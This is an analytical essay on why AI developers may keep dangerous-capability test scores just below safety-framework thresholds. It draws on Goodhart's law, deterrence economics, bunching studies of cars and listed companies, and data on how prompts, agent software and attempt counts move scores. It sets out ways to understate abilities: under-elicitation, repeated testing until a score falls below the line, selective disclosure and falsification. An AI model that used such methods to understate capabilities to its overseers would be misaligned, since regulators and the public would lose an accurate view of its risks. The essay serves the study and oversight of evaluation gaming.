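# Incentives to stay below score thresholds that carry costly obligations

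## Why does a score change once crossing a line is costly?

Many rules attach a duty to a measured number. A car whose exhaust exceeds a limit cannot go on sale, a bank whose risk measure rises must hold more capital, and an AI model that shows enough dangerous ability must have extra safeguards. A *score threshold* is the fixed value above which the duty applies. Whoever faces the test has a reason to want a score just below the threshold. They can get there honestly, by making the car cleaner or the model less dangerous, or they can lower the score without changing the car or the model. The second approach is usually called *gaming*, and it may be legal or illegal.

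AI developers have only recently faced such thresholds. Since 2023 the leading companies have published *safety frameworks*, policies that match safeguards to a model's abilities. Each framework defines *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that trigger the safeguards or a review. The developer normally runs much of the testing and decides what the results mean, so the company that a high score would burden has a good deal of control over the score.

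### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, the American psychologist Donald Campbell (1979) described the general problem in what he called a pessimistic law. The more a quantitative indicator is used for social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". On this account, the number describes the activity less accurately, and the activity itself gets worse.

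Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling pupils for fees that depended on gains in test scores, and an outside evaluator found them teaching the answers to items on the final test. During President Nixon's crackdown on crime, police recorded fewer offences and moved others into less serious categories. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had almost none. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the vote, while very little had depended on the census until recently.

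Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply, and each chose the measure of it that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), reposted on a central banking blog, that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a throwaway line, with no deeper analysis behind it. The conference took place in July 1975 and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the papers in 1976, according to *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia*.

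The most quoted version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper about the audit of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence is catchier than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim, since it covers any measure and leaves it no value. Goodhart described a tendency, and he applied it to a *regularity*, meaning an observed link between two things.

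Goodhart's own wording is the more useful of the two for score thresholds. A rule-maker who sets a line relies on a regularity, such as that models scoring under 60 on some test cannot help a novice make a weapon. Researchers will usually have observed that link when nobody had a reason to score 59. Goodhart's remark is a reason to expect the link to weaken once someone does. How much it weakens is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between tests.

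Goodhart also made a point that the slogan leaves out. Authorities that set a target want to report success, so they may hold back from intervening when they notice the firms they regulate manipulating the outcome.

### Chance, selection and manipulation

A score can mislead even when no one intends it to. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish the mechanisms grouped under that law. They use $G$ for what the regulator cares about and $M$ for the measure that stands in for it, and they consider a regulator who accepts only cases where $M$ is at least some cutoff $c$. In a test of danger, $G$ is the hazard and the inequality is reversed, so cases escape the duty when $M < c$.

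Their simplest mechanism, the *regressional* one, is plain noise:

$$M = G + \text{random error}$$

Selecting on $M$ always selects partly on the error. Suppose the line is at 60, a model's true level is 62, and the test has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The model will score under the line about 34% of the time by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with any inexact measure.

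In the *extremal* mechanism, the link between measure and goal holds in the ordinary range but fails outside it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Danger tests can have the same weakness, because questions written for weaker models may be too easy at the level of ability where a stronger model becomes worrying. The *causal* mechanism comes from the regulator's own action, as when someone uses wind measurements to site many windmills, which then change the wind.

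The *adversarial* mechanism requires a second party with its own aims, and it is the mechanism that Manheim and Garrabrant link most closely to Campbell's law. One form of it is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. In this form, the regulator adds an incentive to the agent's existing goals. The agent then looks for another cause $Y$ of the measure, one that nobody had observed or that had stayed constant when the regulator studied the system, and changes it.

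In AI testing, an obvious candidate for $Y$ is *elicitation*, the work of drawing out a model's full ability with well-chosen prompts, software tools, repeated attempts or further training. Language models do not display their full ability by default. If a rule-maker calibrated a line on thoroughly elicited models, a developer that puts less effort into elicitation will get a lower score for an equally dangerous model. Such testing is called *under-elicitation*, whatever the reason for the lower effort.

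An agent can also exploit existing noise in the score. Suppose again that a model has a true level of 62, but its developer may repeat the test up to three times and stop at the first result under 60. The chance of a final score below the line rises from 34% to about 72%, assuming the errors are independent. The developer has not changed the model or misreported a result, and someone who sees only the final score of 59 cannot distinguish this developer from one that tested once and was lucky.

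### When the reward is for a low score

When a high score triggers costly obligations, developers have an incentive to look weak. Most worries about AI benchmarks concern the opposite problem, inflated scores, because developers advertise high results on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Scores are inflated when test questions leak into the training data or a company publishes the best of many runs. The Texarkana contractors similarly inflated children's scores.

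Campbell described police who downgraded offences because their superiors wanted low numbers. He also passed on rumours that some school programmes gave the autumn test in a way that kept scores as low as possible, so that the gains by spring would look larger.

The direction of the incentive matters because low scores are much easier to produce than high ones. A developer needs a model with real ability, or access to the answers, to raise a score, but it can lower one by making fewer attempts, using plainer prompts or testing for less time. Each of these omissions also has an innocent explanation, since testing costs money and release dates are tight. A high score on a test of dangerous ability is therefore fairly strong evidence that the ability exists, unless the answers leaked, while a low score is evidence of safety only to the extent that somebody tried hard to get a high one.

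The same companies also have a reason not to understate their models' abilities, because they use those abilities to sell the models. A developer that advertises its model's research skills will have trouble presenting it as a poor researcher in a safety test. This should restrain gaming where the dangerous ability is also a selling point, as it is for software work and AI research, but less so for abilities that few honest customers want, such as help with producing a pathogen.

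### What crossing a line costs an AI developer

The strength of the incentive depends on what follows from a high score. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company committed at the time to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability. A pause is about as expensive a consequence as a company in a commercial race can face. GovAI adds that frameworks of this kind have since served as a basis for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, so some commitments that began as voluntary now have legal duties alongside them.

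Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July 2026, is less strict about delay but covers everything else at greater length. Anthropic will treat the policy's threshold for automated research and development as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also treat the threshold as met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably related to AI doing the research.

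Anthropic sets the threshold for that acceleration at a doubling of the rate of progress. The company must "observe or expect" this doubling relative to both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of using it each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so a doubled year would have to deliver roughly that much. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the change.

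Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's plan has several parts:

- ambitious research projects aimed at protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
- comprehensive logs of all critical development work, with AI systems searching them for security problems and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- systematic assessments of how its models behave, and in-house attacks on its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme do;
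- published risk reports on all this, with review by at least one disinterested outside party.

Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic has yet to match them. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider a pause but does not promise one. Its stated reason is that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. As a side effect, crossing the line now has milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had in 2023, so the company has less to gain from a low score, but the line also constrains the company less.

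A lower threshold in the same policy covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical and biological weapons. The costly measures at this threshold are more ordinary and already in place: classifiers that screen conversations, vetting of users who need exemptions, payments to people who find ways around the safeguards, and tighter security for the model itself.

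OpenAI and Google DeepMind set comparable thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it by acting as a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards adequate to that level. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has a level at which use of a model has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates, but it gives no figure. Reaching that level calls for stronger security and a written safety case that the company reviews before wide release. Both companies revise these documents, and later versions may word the thresholds differently.

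### Numbers and judgements

None of these thresholds is defined by a test score. Anthropic's and OpenAI's research thresholds contain figures, but someone has to estimate the quantity and, in Anthropic's case, how fast progress would have been without AI. The weapons threshold depends on the meaning of "significantly". Test scores serve as evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind, for example, described early-warning tests with alert levels meant to trigger before a model reaches the threshold itself.

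In its 2024 revision, Anthropic replaced evaluations specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is sufficiently far from the threshold, because preset tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. The drawback is that such arguments are more subjective. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that the model had not crossed the threshold then in force for AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

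Outsiders with good access can interpret the same evidence differently. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's conclusions about its models as of mid-July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is about where an imprecise threshold lies and is not evidence that anyone skewed a result.

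Later events suggest that developers do not always hide a crossing. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written, in the technical document for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. Anthropic therefore declared the line crossed when it could have waited for stronger evidence. But its policy no longer made a pause automatic, and it was offering shares to investors, who may welcome news of fast progress and to whom it owed candour about risks. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a company would behave if crossing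 meant stopping.

Relying on judgement instead of a published threshold changes the opportunities for gaming more than it removes them. Developers have no score to aim just below, but they have more room to decide which tests count and how much doubt is tolerable. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on a risk report, and the board and an oversight trust learn of it afterwards. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with competitors, however, both the board and the trust must approve.

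### Four kinds of conduct

A developer that ends up below a line may have done any of several things, and they deserve very different responses.

A score may fall because a company has *reduced the hazard*. If it removes detailed material on pathogens from its training data and the model can no longer help a would-be attacker, the lower score is accurate and the threshold has worked as intended. But a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score low and still have the knowledge, which is available to anyone who can remove the refusals.

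The developer may have *used its discretion lawfully*, since every test leaves choices open about timing, effort and method. In October 2024, Anthropic reported on its first year under its own policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques that tend to raise scores, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low, and it used the three extra days to improve elicitation. It disclosed the gap unprompted, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone left the gap to keep a score down. Leaving the same gap in order to stay below a threshold would be gaming, though it might not break any rule.

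*Selective disclosure* means publishing true results and leaving out the inconvenient ones, as when a developer tests three times and reports only the 59. Outsiders find withholding hard to interpret because there are respectable reasons for it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had seen the material, could publish its main conclusions about risk, and had the right to disclose that there were redactions. Readers who haven't seen the material have to trust Anthropic's stated reason.

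*Falsification* covers inventing or altering results, and rigging a product to behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. It is the easiest of the four to condemn and the most likely to be a crime. Developers also need it least if they can get the same score through lawful discretion.

A reported score of 59, when the line is 60, is compatible with all four explanations and with a model whose true level is 59. To tell these apart, an investigator needs a record of every run (including unpublished ones), an account of how much effort went into elicitation, and ideally a second test by someone who gains nothing from a low result. Even with this evidence, the investigator will often learn what the developer did but not why.

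## How strong is the pull to stay just below a line?

Economists usually model the decision to break a rule as a comparison of costs and benefits. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits. The reasoning also fits a developer whose model is about to score above a threshold, even if scoring lower would break no law.

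Let $K$ be the cost of crossing the line, including safeguards, delay and lost sales, and let $c$ be the cost of holding the score down. If $p$ is the chance that someone detects this and $F$ is the penalty that follows, holding the score down pays when

$$K > c + pF$$

Take some invented figures as an illustration. Crossing would cost a developer $50 million, holding the score down costs $2 million, the penalty is $100 million and the chance of detection is 5%. The right-hand side comes to 2 + 0.05 × 100, or $7 million, so the developer comes out $43 million ahead by staying under the line. To deter it, the regulator would need a chance of detection of at least

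$$p^* = \frac{K-c}{F} = \frac{50-2}{100} = 48\%$$

The alternative is to leave detection at 5% and raise the penalty to $960 million. The actual penalties for AI developers vary from law to law, but the arithmetic is the same.

The result depends mostly on how large the saving is compared with the penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies nearly the same inequality to India's data-protection law, with a more encouraging result. In its example, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a sanction would cost 2.5 billion in fines and 1 billion in lost reputation. The company therefore complies as long as the combined chance of a breach and a sanction is above about 2.9%. The chapter concludes that the regulator's ability to detect offences matters more than the size of the fine. In the AI example, the saving is almost half the penalty, so catching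 one offender in three would not be enough to deter offences.

The inequality assumes that the developer saves $K$ for good, but a regulator who catches the developer will probably impose the original obligations as well. The developer then risks $F + K$, and the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 48% to 32%. The inequality also assumes that the regulator makes no mistakes, and allowing for them raises the figure again. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in *law, public enforcement of* that deterrence weakens when authorities clear the guilty, and also when they punish the innocent, because honest conduct then offers less protection. If the regulator clears 20% of the guilty parties it investigates and punishes 10% of the innocent ones, the deterrent effect of the expected penalty falls by 30%, and $p^*$ in the original example rises to about 69%. Both mistakes are likely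 with low test scores, since weak elicitation often has an innocent cause.

A developer that only uses the discretion a test leaves open may face no penalty. The condition then becomes $K > c$, which holds in the example because $K$ is \$50 million and $c$ is \$2 million. Even \$2 million may be too high for $c$. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a company could understate dangerous abilities, including putting minimal effort into elicitation, giving outside testers a weaker version of the model, skipping relevant tests and leaving out key results. Several of these save money, so $c$ can be negative.

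Evidence from pollution gives little support for adding a large reputational loss to $F$. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies caught breaking environmental law lost a significant amount of market value, but the loss was about as large as the legal penalties, which leaves little to attribute to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and found no significant reputational penalty on average. A plausible explanation is that most victims of pollution are not the polluter's customers. Many victims of a dangerous AI model would not be the developer's customers either, although customers and investors who had relied on the safety results might react more strongly.

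### Splitting one large obligation into steps

Much of the pull in the example comes from imposing the whole $50 million at one line. Suppose the regulator spreads the obligations over five lines, each adding $10 million. Moving a model from just above one of these lines to just below it then saves $10 million. That is still more than $7 million, but an 8% chance of detection is enough to deter it. With ten lines of $5 million each, even a 5% chance is enough.

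More steps also mean more lines, so more models will be close to one. A developer could still save the full $50 million by pushing its score below all of them. This takes a larger distortion, which should cost more and be easier to notice. But if the penalty for hiding 20 points is the same as for hiding one, a developer that has decided to cheat has little reason to stop at one. Polinsky and Shavell discuss the remedy, called marginal deterrence: sanctions should rise with the harm, so that a firm already willing to pollute a river has a reason to release less. However, a steep schedule may need such low penalties at the bottom that they deter nobody from minor offences.

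A *notch* is economists' term for a point where a tiny change in a measure causes a jump in cost or benefit. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a survey of the subject, gives the example of an American tax credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim 50% of up to $2,000 in deposits, but at $30,001 the rate fell to 20%. One extra dollar of income could cost them $600.

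Other notches depend on the characteristics of a product. Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, and manufacturers responded by building a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. AI capability thresholds resemble this case more than the tax credit, because they also classify a product by its characteristics. Slemrod observes that such lines usually depend on several characteristics that are hard to quantify.

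He concludes that notches are worse than smooth schedules unless they are simpler to administer or easier for people to notice. For AI, notches may also be worth keeping because some safeguards don't come in small amounts. For example, half of a security upgrade may stop very few attackers.

### Car makers and the Gas Guzzler Tax

If people respond to a notch, there should be more cases than expected just on its favourable side and fewer on the other, a pattern known as *bunching*. Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, looked for it in the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which manufacturers pay on cars with poor fuel economy. Since 1991 the tax has been $5,400 on a car rated at 14.4 miles per gallon and $4,500 on one rated at 14.5, a difference of $900 per car. The tax drops in this way at each rating ending in .5, until it disappears at 22.5.

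Among the 1,221 taxed models from 1991 to 2009, 150 had ratings ending in .5 and 99 had ratings ending in .4. If both endings were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 7 times in 10,000. The result barely changed when Sallee and Slemrod allowed for the overall shape of the distribution, in case higher ratings were more common.

The effect was largest at 22.5 miles per gallon, where clearing the line saves a manufacturer $1,000 per car and avoids the official gas guzzler label. Based on the rest of the distribution, 57% of the cars within one mile per gallon of this line would be expected to fall above it, but 82% did.

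Best-selling models were more likely to be on the favourable side, as expected if re-engineering a model costs about the same no matter how many cars the company sells. The exceptions were ultra-luxury cars with very poor fuel economy. Sallee and Slemrod suggest that buyers of these cars may not care about a few hundred dollars, or may even see a low rating as a sign of power.

Engineering or the test itself, rather than the tax, might produce extra ratings at .5. To check, Sallee and Slemrod calculated the same rating for vehicles that owed nothing. They found no bunching among 5,422 cars that were too efficient for the tax or among 3,236 exempt light trucks with fuel economy in the taxed range. Decimal endings were also spread roughly evenly in the individual car ratings that the government uses to calculate each manufacturer's fleet average, where nothing changes at .5.

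The historical evidence also fits. Between 1980 and 1983 the government raised the top line from 15 to 19 miles per gallon in stages, and each time most of the cars that would have fallen just short of the new line disappeared. This evidence is less conclusive because a separate fuel economy programme was pushing all ratings upward in the same years.

In March 2007, the Canadian government announced rebates for efficient vehicles and taxes on inefficient ones, with amounts that jumped at set thresholds. The industry said the announcement took it by surprise. Manufacturers had already designed and rated their 2007 models but could still adjust their 2008 models, so comparing the two years resembles an experiment. Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 models across the two years. Of the 46 whose tax or rebate changed, 41 moved to a better bracket and 5 to a worse one.

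Ordinary technical progress could explain some of that. But among models that had been within 0.3 litres per 100 kilometres of a better bracket in 2007 and whose fuel consumption then changed, 26 ended up in the better bracket by less than about 0.2 litres, and only 3 fell short by a similar margin. Progress alone is unlikely to put so many more models just inside the better bracket than just outside it.

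Bunching shows that manufacturers were aiming at the line, but not that they cheated. An investigator would have to examine the cars to learn how they reached it. US rules required manufacturers to report every valid test and average the results, so they could gain little by repeating a test until they got a lucky score. According to Sallee and Slemrod, manufacturers can instead fit lighter parts, use low-friction lubricants or make small aerodynamic changes late in the design process. These changes save fuel on the road as well as in the laboratory, so they are not gaming. A more doubtful case is a device that forces a manual gearbox from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Many drivers believe that manufacturers install it to reduce the tax, and other companies sell kits that they say disable it.

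Even honest responses to a notch can waste money. The Gas Guzzler Tax averages about $800 per mile per gallon, and Sallee and Slemrod assume for the sake of argument that this equals the benefit to society of one extra mile per gallon. With a notch of $800 at 14.5 miles per gallon, a manufacturer that raises a car from 14.4 to 14.5 saves $800, or $8,000 per mile per gallon, but saves nothing by making the same improvement to a car already at 14.5. Manufacturers near a line will therefore pay for improvements that cost up to ten times their benefit to society, while others neglect cheap ones.

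Their formula for the net gain to society is

$$\text{net gain} = \left(e - \frac{\tau}{2}\right)\Delta X$$

where $e$ is the benefit of one mile per gallon, $\tau$ is the average reward that manufacturers actually faced for it and $\Delta X$ is the total improvement. The half appears because the cost of the changes ranges from nothing up to $\tau$, so the average cost is about $\tau/2$. Society loses whenever $\tau$ is more than twice $e$. Sallee and Slemrod estimate $\tau$ at $4,766, which gives a loss of $10.50 per car, whereas a smooth schedule would have produced a gain of $2.70. The figures cover only late adjustments and leave out whatever good the tax did by influencing the basic design of cars.

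A threshold for AI models could have a similar effect. If the threshold is 60, a developer whose model scores 61 has a strong reason to spend money on lowering that score by two points, even if the same money would reduce danger far more in a model that scores 80.

### Inferring the cost of a rule from bunching

Bunching can also show how much companies dislike a rule. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, applied this idea to listed American companies. Several disclosure and governance rules apply only when a company's *public float*, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, is above a fixed amount. The researchers found bunching below three such lines, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. They found none in years when a line had no rule attached, or at arbitrary amounts chosen for comparison.

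The companies reduced their float mainly by paying more to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, and they borrowed to fill the gap. Their investment did not change. Companies just below a line were also more likely to release bad news in the quarter when the float counted, but not in the following quarter.

To put a price on the rules, Ewens and colleagues reason about the company that finds it hardest to decide. A company whose natural float is slightly above the line can get under it cheaply. The further above it starts, the more it must borrow and the more the excess debt costs. At some distance $d^*$ a company is indifferent between shrinking its float and obeying the rule. The conduct is lawful, so $pF$ is zero, and for this company

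$$K = c(d^*)$$

Anyone who knows $d^*$ and the cost of excess debt can therefore calculate $K$ without asking the company.

The distance comes from the size of the bunching. Let $f_0$ be the density of companies one would expect at the line if there were no rule. If every company within $d^*$ of the line drops below it, the share of companies below the line is too high by about $f_0 d^*$. This surplus shrinks to zero as one moves a distance $d^*$ above the line. On a graph of cumulative shares it forms a triangle with area $A = f_0 (d^*)^2/2$, so

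$$d^* = \sqrt{\frac{2A}{f_0}}$$

Because share prices fluctuate and companies can't set their float exactly, the method uses an area rather than a sharp spike at the line. The 2022 draft gives the following estimates for the undecided company at each line.

| Line | Main duties above it | Its float without the rule | Net cost of the rule per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | $26,000 |
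| $75 million | Outside audit of internal controls, earlier filing | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million | Loss of several exemptions for newly listed companies | $838 million | $710,000 |

In the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2024, Ewens and colleagues estimate the cost of the three rules at 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the lines. For the median listed company, they estimate a total of 4.3%, with a range of 2.1% to 6.3% depending on how they extrapolate from companies near a line to the rest. These figures subtract benefits to the company, such as cheaper capital, but not benefits to the public, so a high figure doesn't mean a rule is bad.

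These estimates are useful partly because companies exaggerate what regulation costs them. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) inferred the cost of the Dodd–Frank Act, the main US banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, from how banks bunched below its size limits. The cost was substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own figures. A regulator has reason to be just as wary of a developer's own figure for $K$.

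Most of the companies that Ewens and colleagues studied stayed under the line for only a few years. In an article from Columbia Business School, Ewens explains that companies eventually cross it because manipulating the float takes time and energy, and their real aim is to grow. AI developers are in a similar position because each new model tends to be more capable than the last. Holding a score down would mostly delay their obligations, though in a close race a few months may matter a good deal.

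### Why bunching is hard to find among AI models

Researchers have looked for bunching in many other places, including mergers just below the size that parties must report. There are far too few AI test scores to do the same with them. Ewens and colleagues considered a few thousand companies a fairly small sample. Of the taxed cars with ratings next to a line, 60% were on the favourable side, and that pattern was convincing because there were 249 of them. If 6 out of 10 AI models near a threshold were just below it, chance alone would put at least that many there 38% of the time. Ten models from a handful of developers also wouldn't be independent of one another.

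Current capability thresholds are not fixed test scores, so researchers also have no cutoff around which to count cases. When a test produces a score, the developer may not publish it, and researchers would most want to see the unpublished scores.

The method requires an estimate of how scores would be distributed without the rule. Studies of cars and listed companies based this estimate on exempt vehicles, earlier years, or years after a rule had lapsed. According to the Columbia article, the approach does not work for new rules and applies only to thresholds based on size. AI models change so quickly that models from before a rule are a poor comparison for later ones.

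We could infer little about $K$ even from clear bunching. The estimate for listed companies works because excess debt has a known and sizeable cost. If a developer can lower a score by five points with almost no effort or expense, it may do so to avoid a trivial obligation as readily as a ruinous one. A lack of visible bunching would not be reassuring either, since a developer worried about suspicion could aim well below the line with little extra effort or expense.

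### Reasons to want a high score

The model so far gives developers only reasons to score low. They also earn money and investment by looking capable, and they may gain trust by admitting that a model is dangerous. If $B$ stands for everything a developer would give up by appearing weaker or less candid, holding the score down pays only when

$$K > c + pF + B$$

In the invented example, the incentive disappears once $B$ is more than $43 million. This is not a large sum for a leading developer that markets its models on their abilities.

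Car makers respond to this sort of reward too. US window labels show fuel economy in whole miles per gallon, so a tiny improvement can raise the number that buyers see, whether or not the car owes any tax. Sallee and Slemrod found that 742 of the 1,382 city ratings next to a rounding point were on the side that rounds up, compared with 691 in an even split. A higher rating both attracts buyers and reduces the tax for a car maker, whereas an AI developer has to weigh the appeal of a higher score against the obligations it could trigger.

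In accounting fraud, the motives to look strong and to avoid costs can conflict, because inflated profits impress investors but may increase a company's tax. In *How Much Will Firms Pay for Earnings That Do Not Exist?* (2004), Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew examined companies accused of overstating their profits. The median company paid eight cents in extra income tax for each dollar of invented profit, and together the companies paid about $320 million in tax on roughly $3.36 billion that they had never earned. The study shows that a company may pay heavily to look strong even when reporting a lower profit would have saved it money, but it can't show how common this preference is, because it covered only companies already suspected of inflating their profits.

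These companies could have tried to show investors a high profit and the tax authority a low one. The likely reason they didn't is in the title of the University of Michigan's summary, *Firms are willing to pay taxes on fraudulent earnings to avoid suspicion*. An AI developer risks the same kind of suspicion if it advertises a skill on which its model does badly in a safety test. For abilities it does not sell, such as help with weapons, $B$ is close to zero and the original inequality applies.

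Companies can also benefit from candour. Ewens and colleagues note that some companies below a line may choose to comply with the rule anyway, if the signal to investors is worth more than the cost of compliance. Anthropic may have had a partly similar reason for announcing that it had met its own research threshold. But a developer gains little extra trust from candour unless outsiders can distinguish it from one that keeps quiet, and they can't do that without published test records.

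## How far can testing effort move an AI model's score?

A developer can easily hold a score down only if the score depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, cites research in which elicitation (drawing out a model's abilities) improved performance as much as training a model with five to twenty times the computing power. The gain from any one method varies widely, though, and is sometimes too small to measure.

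### Prompts, tools and agent software

Rewording the prompt seems to matter less than it once did, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, using various prompts and randomness settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by a similar amount when Epoch AI changed nothing. Still, some of these runs would have landed above a 77% threshold and others below it.

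On longer tasks, a model works as an agent inside software that supplies its tools and instructions and returns the result of each step. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, switching this software changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) has since recommended replacing the benchmark because it is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have trained on its material.

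An older case shows a much larger gain. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) recounts that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a common kind of security hole, in one benchmark. With new agent software from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

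Gains are not always that large. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which the model succeeds half the time. In February 2026, it compared time horizons measured with its own general-purpose agent software and with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models (METR 2026). Claude Code beat METR's software in 50.7% of random resamples of the results with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work along the way, whereas the agent works alone in its tests. The use of plain software in a safety test is therefore not, by itself, a sign of under-elicitation.

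### The number of attempts

Suppose a model completes a task in 10% of independent attempts, and a rule applies if it has at least a 50% chance of succeeding once within the attempts allowed. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

which gives 47% for six attempts and 52% for seven. The model is below the line if the test allows six attempts and above it if the test allows seven.

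The number of attempts allowed in real tests differs by much more than one. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists the numbers used in earlier hacking evaluations. The last column applies them to the hypothetical 10% task.

| Evaluation | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench benchmark | 3 | 27% |
| NYU CTF benchmark | 5 | 41% |
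| British and American government tests of OpenAI's o1 | 10 | 65% |
| OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini | 12 | 72% |
| Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 96% |

The calculation holds for a single task but not always for an average over many. A model that always solves one of ten tasks and never solves the other nine also averages 10%, but extra attempts don't raise its score.

Measured gains are smaller than the formula might suggest, but still large enough to move a score across a threshold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4. Each model could submit new answers repeatedly within a run, and the run counted as a success if any answer was right. This added 6 percentage points over the first answer alone on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and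 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects.

Feedback accounted for much of the second gain. Resubmission added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they were not. Whether a test of a dangerous capability should give such feedback depends on the capability. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, while a novice following chemical instructions may learn only late, or never, whether they worked.

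McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten separate shorter runs that used the same total amount of computing. Using ten runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but FrontierMath scores barely changed, and three of the newer models did worse there. Newer models generally gained less from separate runs. A rule that fixes the number of attempts but not their length could therefore understate the abilities of the models that regulators most want to measure.

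### The computing budget for each task

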